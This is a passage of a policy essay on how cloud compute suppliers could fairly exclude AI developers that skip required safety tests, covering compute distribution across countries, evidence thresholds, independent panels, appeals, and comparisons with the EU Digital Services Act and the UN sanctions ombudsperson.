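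Computing power for AI is harder to replace than email. The European Union has announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If every chip were a B200, about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, all five sites together would provide 1.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of the European chips would presumably come from Nvidia, so the United States could still block their supply.

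### Countries without a say

Most countries have less to bargain with than the European Union. Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu mapped where large American, Chinese and European cloud companies rent out AI chips. Results that the New York Times published in June 2025 showed AI computing hubs in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

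This gives countries three levels of influence over an exclusion. The United States and China are home to the companies that would exclude developers. Countries such as Germany, Japan and India host some of the machines, so they can inspect the buildings and regulate what happens there, but foreign companies decide which customers to serve. More than 150 countries, including nearly all of Africa and most of South America, have no hub. If their developers were wrongly excluded, their governments would have nothing to withhold in return. They also could not start an exclusion if a foreign company's model were harming their citizens.

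If each hub carried one vote, American companies would have 66% of the votes and could outvote everyone else. They still couldn't enforce the result, because an excluded developer might rent from the Chinese companies' 39 hubs.

The map is a rough guide because it counts hubs rather than chips, leaves out private clusters and specialist providers such as CoreWeave, and predates most of the large data centres under construction in the Gulf. Adding private clusters would probably increase the American share, since the largest belong to American companies.

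Giving every country a vote on each exclusion would be too slow, but governments without compute could help write the rule and choose the people who apply it. Those governments would then have some reason to believe that an exclusion was based on safety and not on American trade policy.

### Building a fair procedure

Suppose an employee of an AI developer tells a cloud company that the developer skipped a required test for biological dangers and plans to release the model in a month. A fair procedure would have to stop a real danger in time and protect a developer whose employee was mistaken.

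The process starts with a rule that suppliers publish before any breach, listing the required tests and the penalties for skipping them. Anthropic had worked for the Pentagon under Anthropic's own usage limits for about two years when Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The ban on Anthropic came seven weeks later. A published rule causes no delay once it exists, although agreeing on it could take months.

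The procedure next needs a standard of evidence, which should rise with the severity of the penalty. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *H* the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost to the developer if it isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Let *H* be $500 million. Pausing 10,000 accelerators for two weeks, at the $480,000 a day calculated earlier, costs about $6.7 million, so a probability of just over 1% would justify the pause. Full exclusion costs $1 billion, so it would require a probability above 67%. In practice the standard for a pause should be well above 1%, or a competitor could stall a developer with a series of flimsy accusations. Requiring accusers to submit their evidence to someone independent would also discourage such accusations.

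That independent person or panel should make the finding. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. A panel on AI developers should exclude anyone employed by a supplier or a competing laboratory, and should have access to test results that suppliers don't see. It could publish its finding and let each supplier decide what to do, to reduce suppliers' exposure to group-boycott claims.

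Before the panel rules, the developer should see the accusation and the evidence and have a chance to answer. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how Claude works if anyone had asked. She relied partly on an August 2026 ruling about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. Under that ruling, the government normally has to disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it labels a company a security risk. The Washington court was more lenient toward the government, holding that urgency justified acting first and that Anthropic's later chance to respond made any lack of notice harmless. But Anthropic remained excluded for the 76 days between receiving the supporting documents on March 19 and the Pentagon's rejection of its reply on June 3.

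If a release is imminent and the damage would be irreversible, a supplier should be able to suspend service without waiting for the developer to reply, but the suspension should expire after 14 days unless the panel renews it. The supplier then has to produce evidence to extend the suspension, and the developer doesn't have to win a case to get its service back.

After a finding, penalties should begin with the mildest that might work. The cloud company could first refuse extra chips, then throttle the run, and close the account only if the developer still wouldn't do the test. The 2010 law under which Hegseth acted similarly required him to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. Lin found only standard wording saying that none were available.

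The developer also needs a way to regain access, and an appeal to people who didn't make the original finding. The United Nations learned this from its list of people accused of supporting al-Qaeda. It added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU could not freeze his assets without telling him why. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes against it or the Security Council takes up the case. The committee removed Kadi in 2012.

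This default could work for AI developers too. Once the panel confirmed that a developer had passed the missing test, suppliers would restore service unless one of them gave a specific reason not to. The first UN ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, later became a judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned her in August 2025, and she lost the use of her credit cards.

### The European model and the cost in time

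The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes some of these duties on internet companies. When a company that hosts customers' content removes it or closes their account because the content is illegal or against its terms, it must tell them the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms such as app stores must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and cannot use software alone to decide them. A dissatisfied user can then go to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

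According to the European Commission, the outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Users cared enough to pursue these cases, so the platforms' overall error rate is probably much lower.

The act would give an excluded AI developer only partial protection. A cloud company counts as a host, but the complaint rules don't apply to ordinary cloud hosting. Even the duty to give reasons seems not to apply when a cloud company closes a developer's account for skipping a test, since that concerns the developer's conduct and not the content it stored.

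| Safeguard | Digital Services Act | Illustrative time for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Clear, public terms | None at the time of a breach |
| Notice and reply | Reasons by the time the restriction begins | 10 days |
| Independent finding on the evidence | None before the platform acts | 30 days |
| Emergency suspension | The platform can act at once | Hours, then up to 14 days before review |
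| Graduated measures | Warning before suspending repeat offenders | 30 days of throttling |
| Appeal | Outside body, normally within 90 days | 45 days |
| Readmission | No general procedure | 10 days to check the missing test |

On these figures, a developer would face its first penalty 40 days after an accusation and full exclusion after 70. If exclusion had to wait for an appeal, it would begin on day 115, and a 90-day training run that started on the day of the accusation would be finished by then. The penalty should therefore usually apply during an appeal, with compensation if the developer wins. Waiting makes more sense if exclusion would destroy the company, as it might a small maker of AI companions.

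The delay of the first 40 days is worthwhile if it prevents enough mistakes. In the earlier example with five suppliers, a 15% error rate made the penalty too weak to deter. Suppose a hearing cut mistaken findings to 3% but let some guilty developers escape, lowering the chance of catching a breach from 80% to 75%. The effective penalty would rise to about $425 million, more than the $400 million the developer could gain by breaking the rule.

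The delay is more dangerous when the developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it could release them during those 40 days. An emergency suspension would have to stop the upload as well as the training run, so hosting sites would need to recognise the panel's warnings too. Even then, a developer with a copy of the weights on its own machines could publish them somewhere else.
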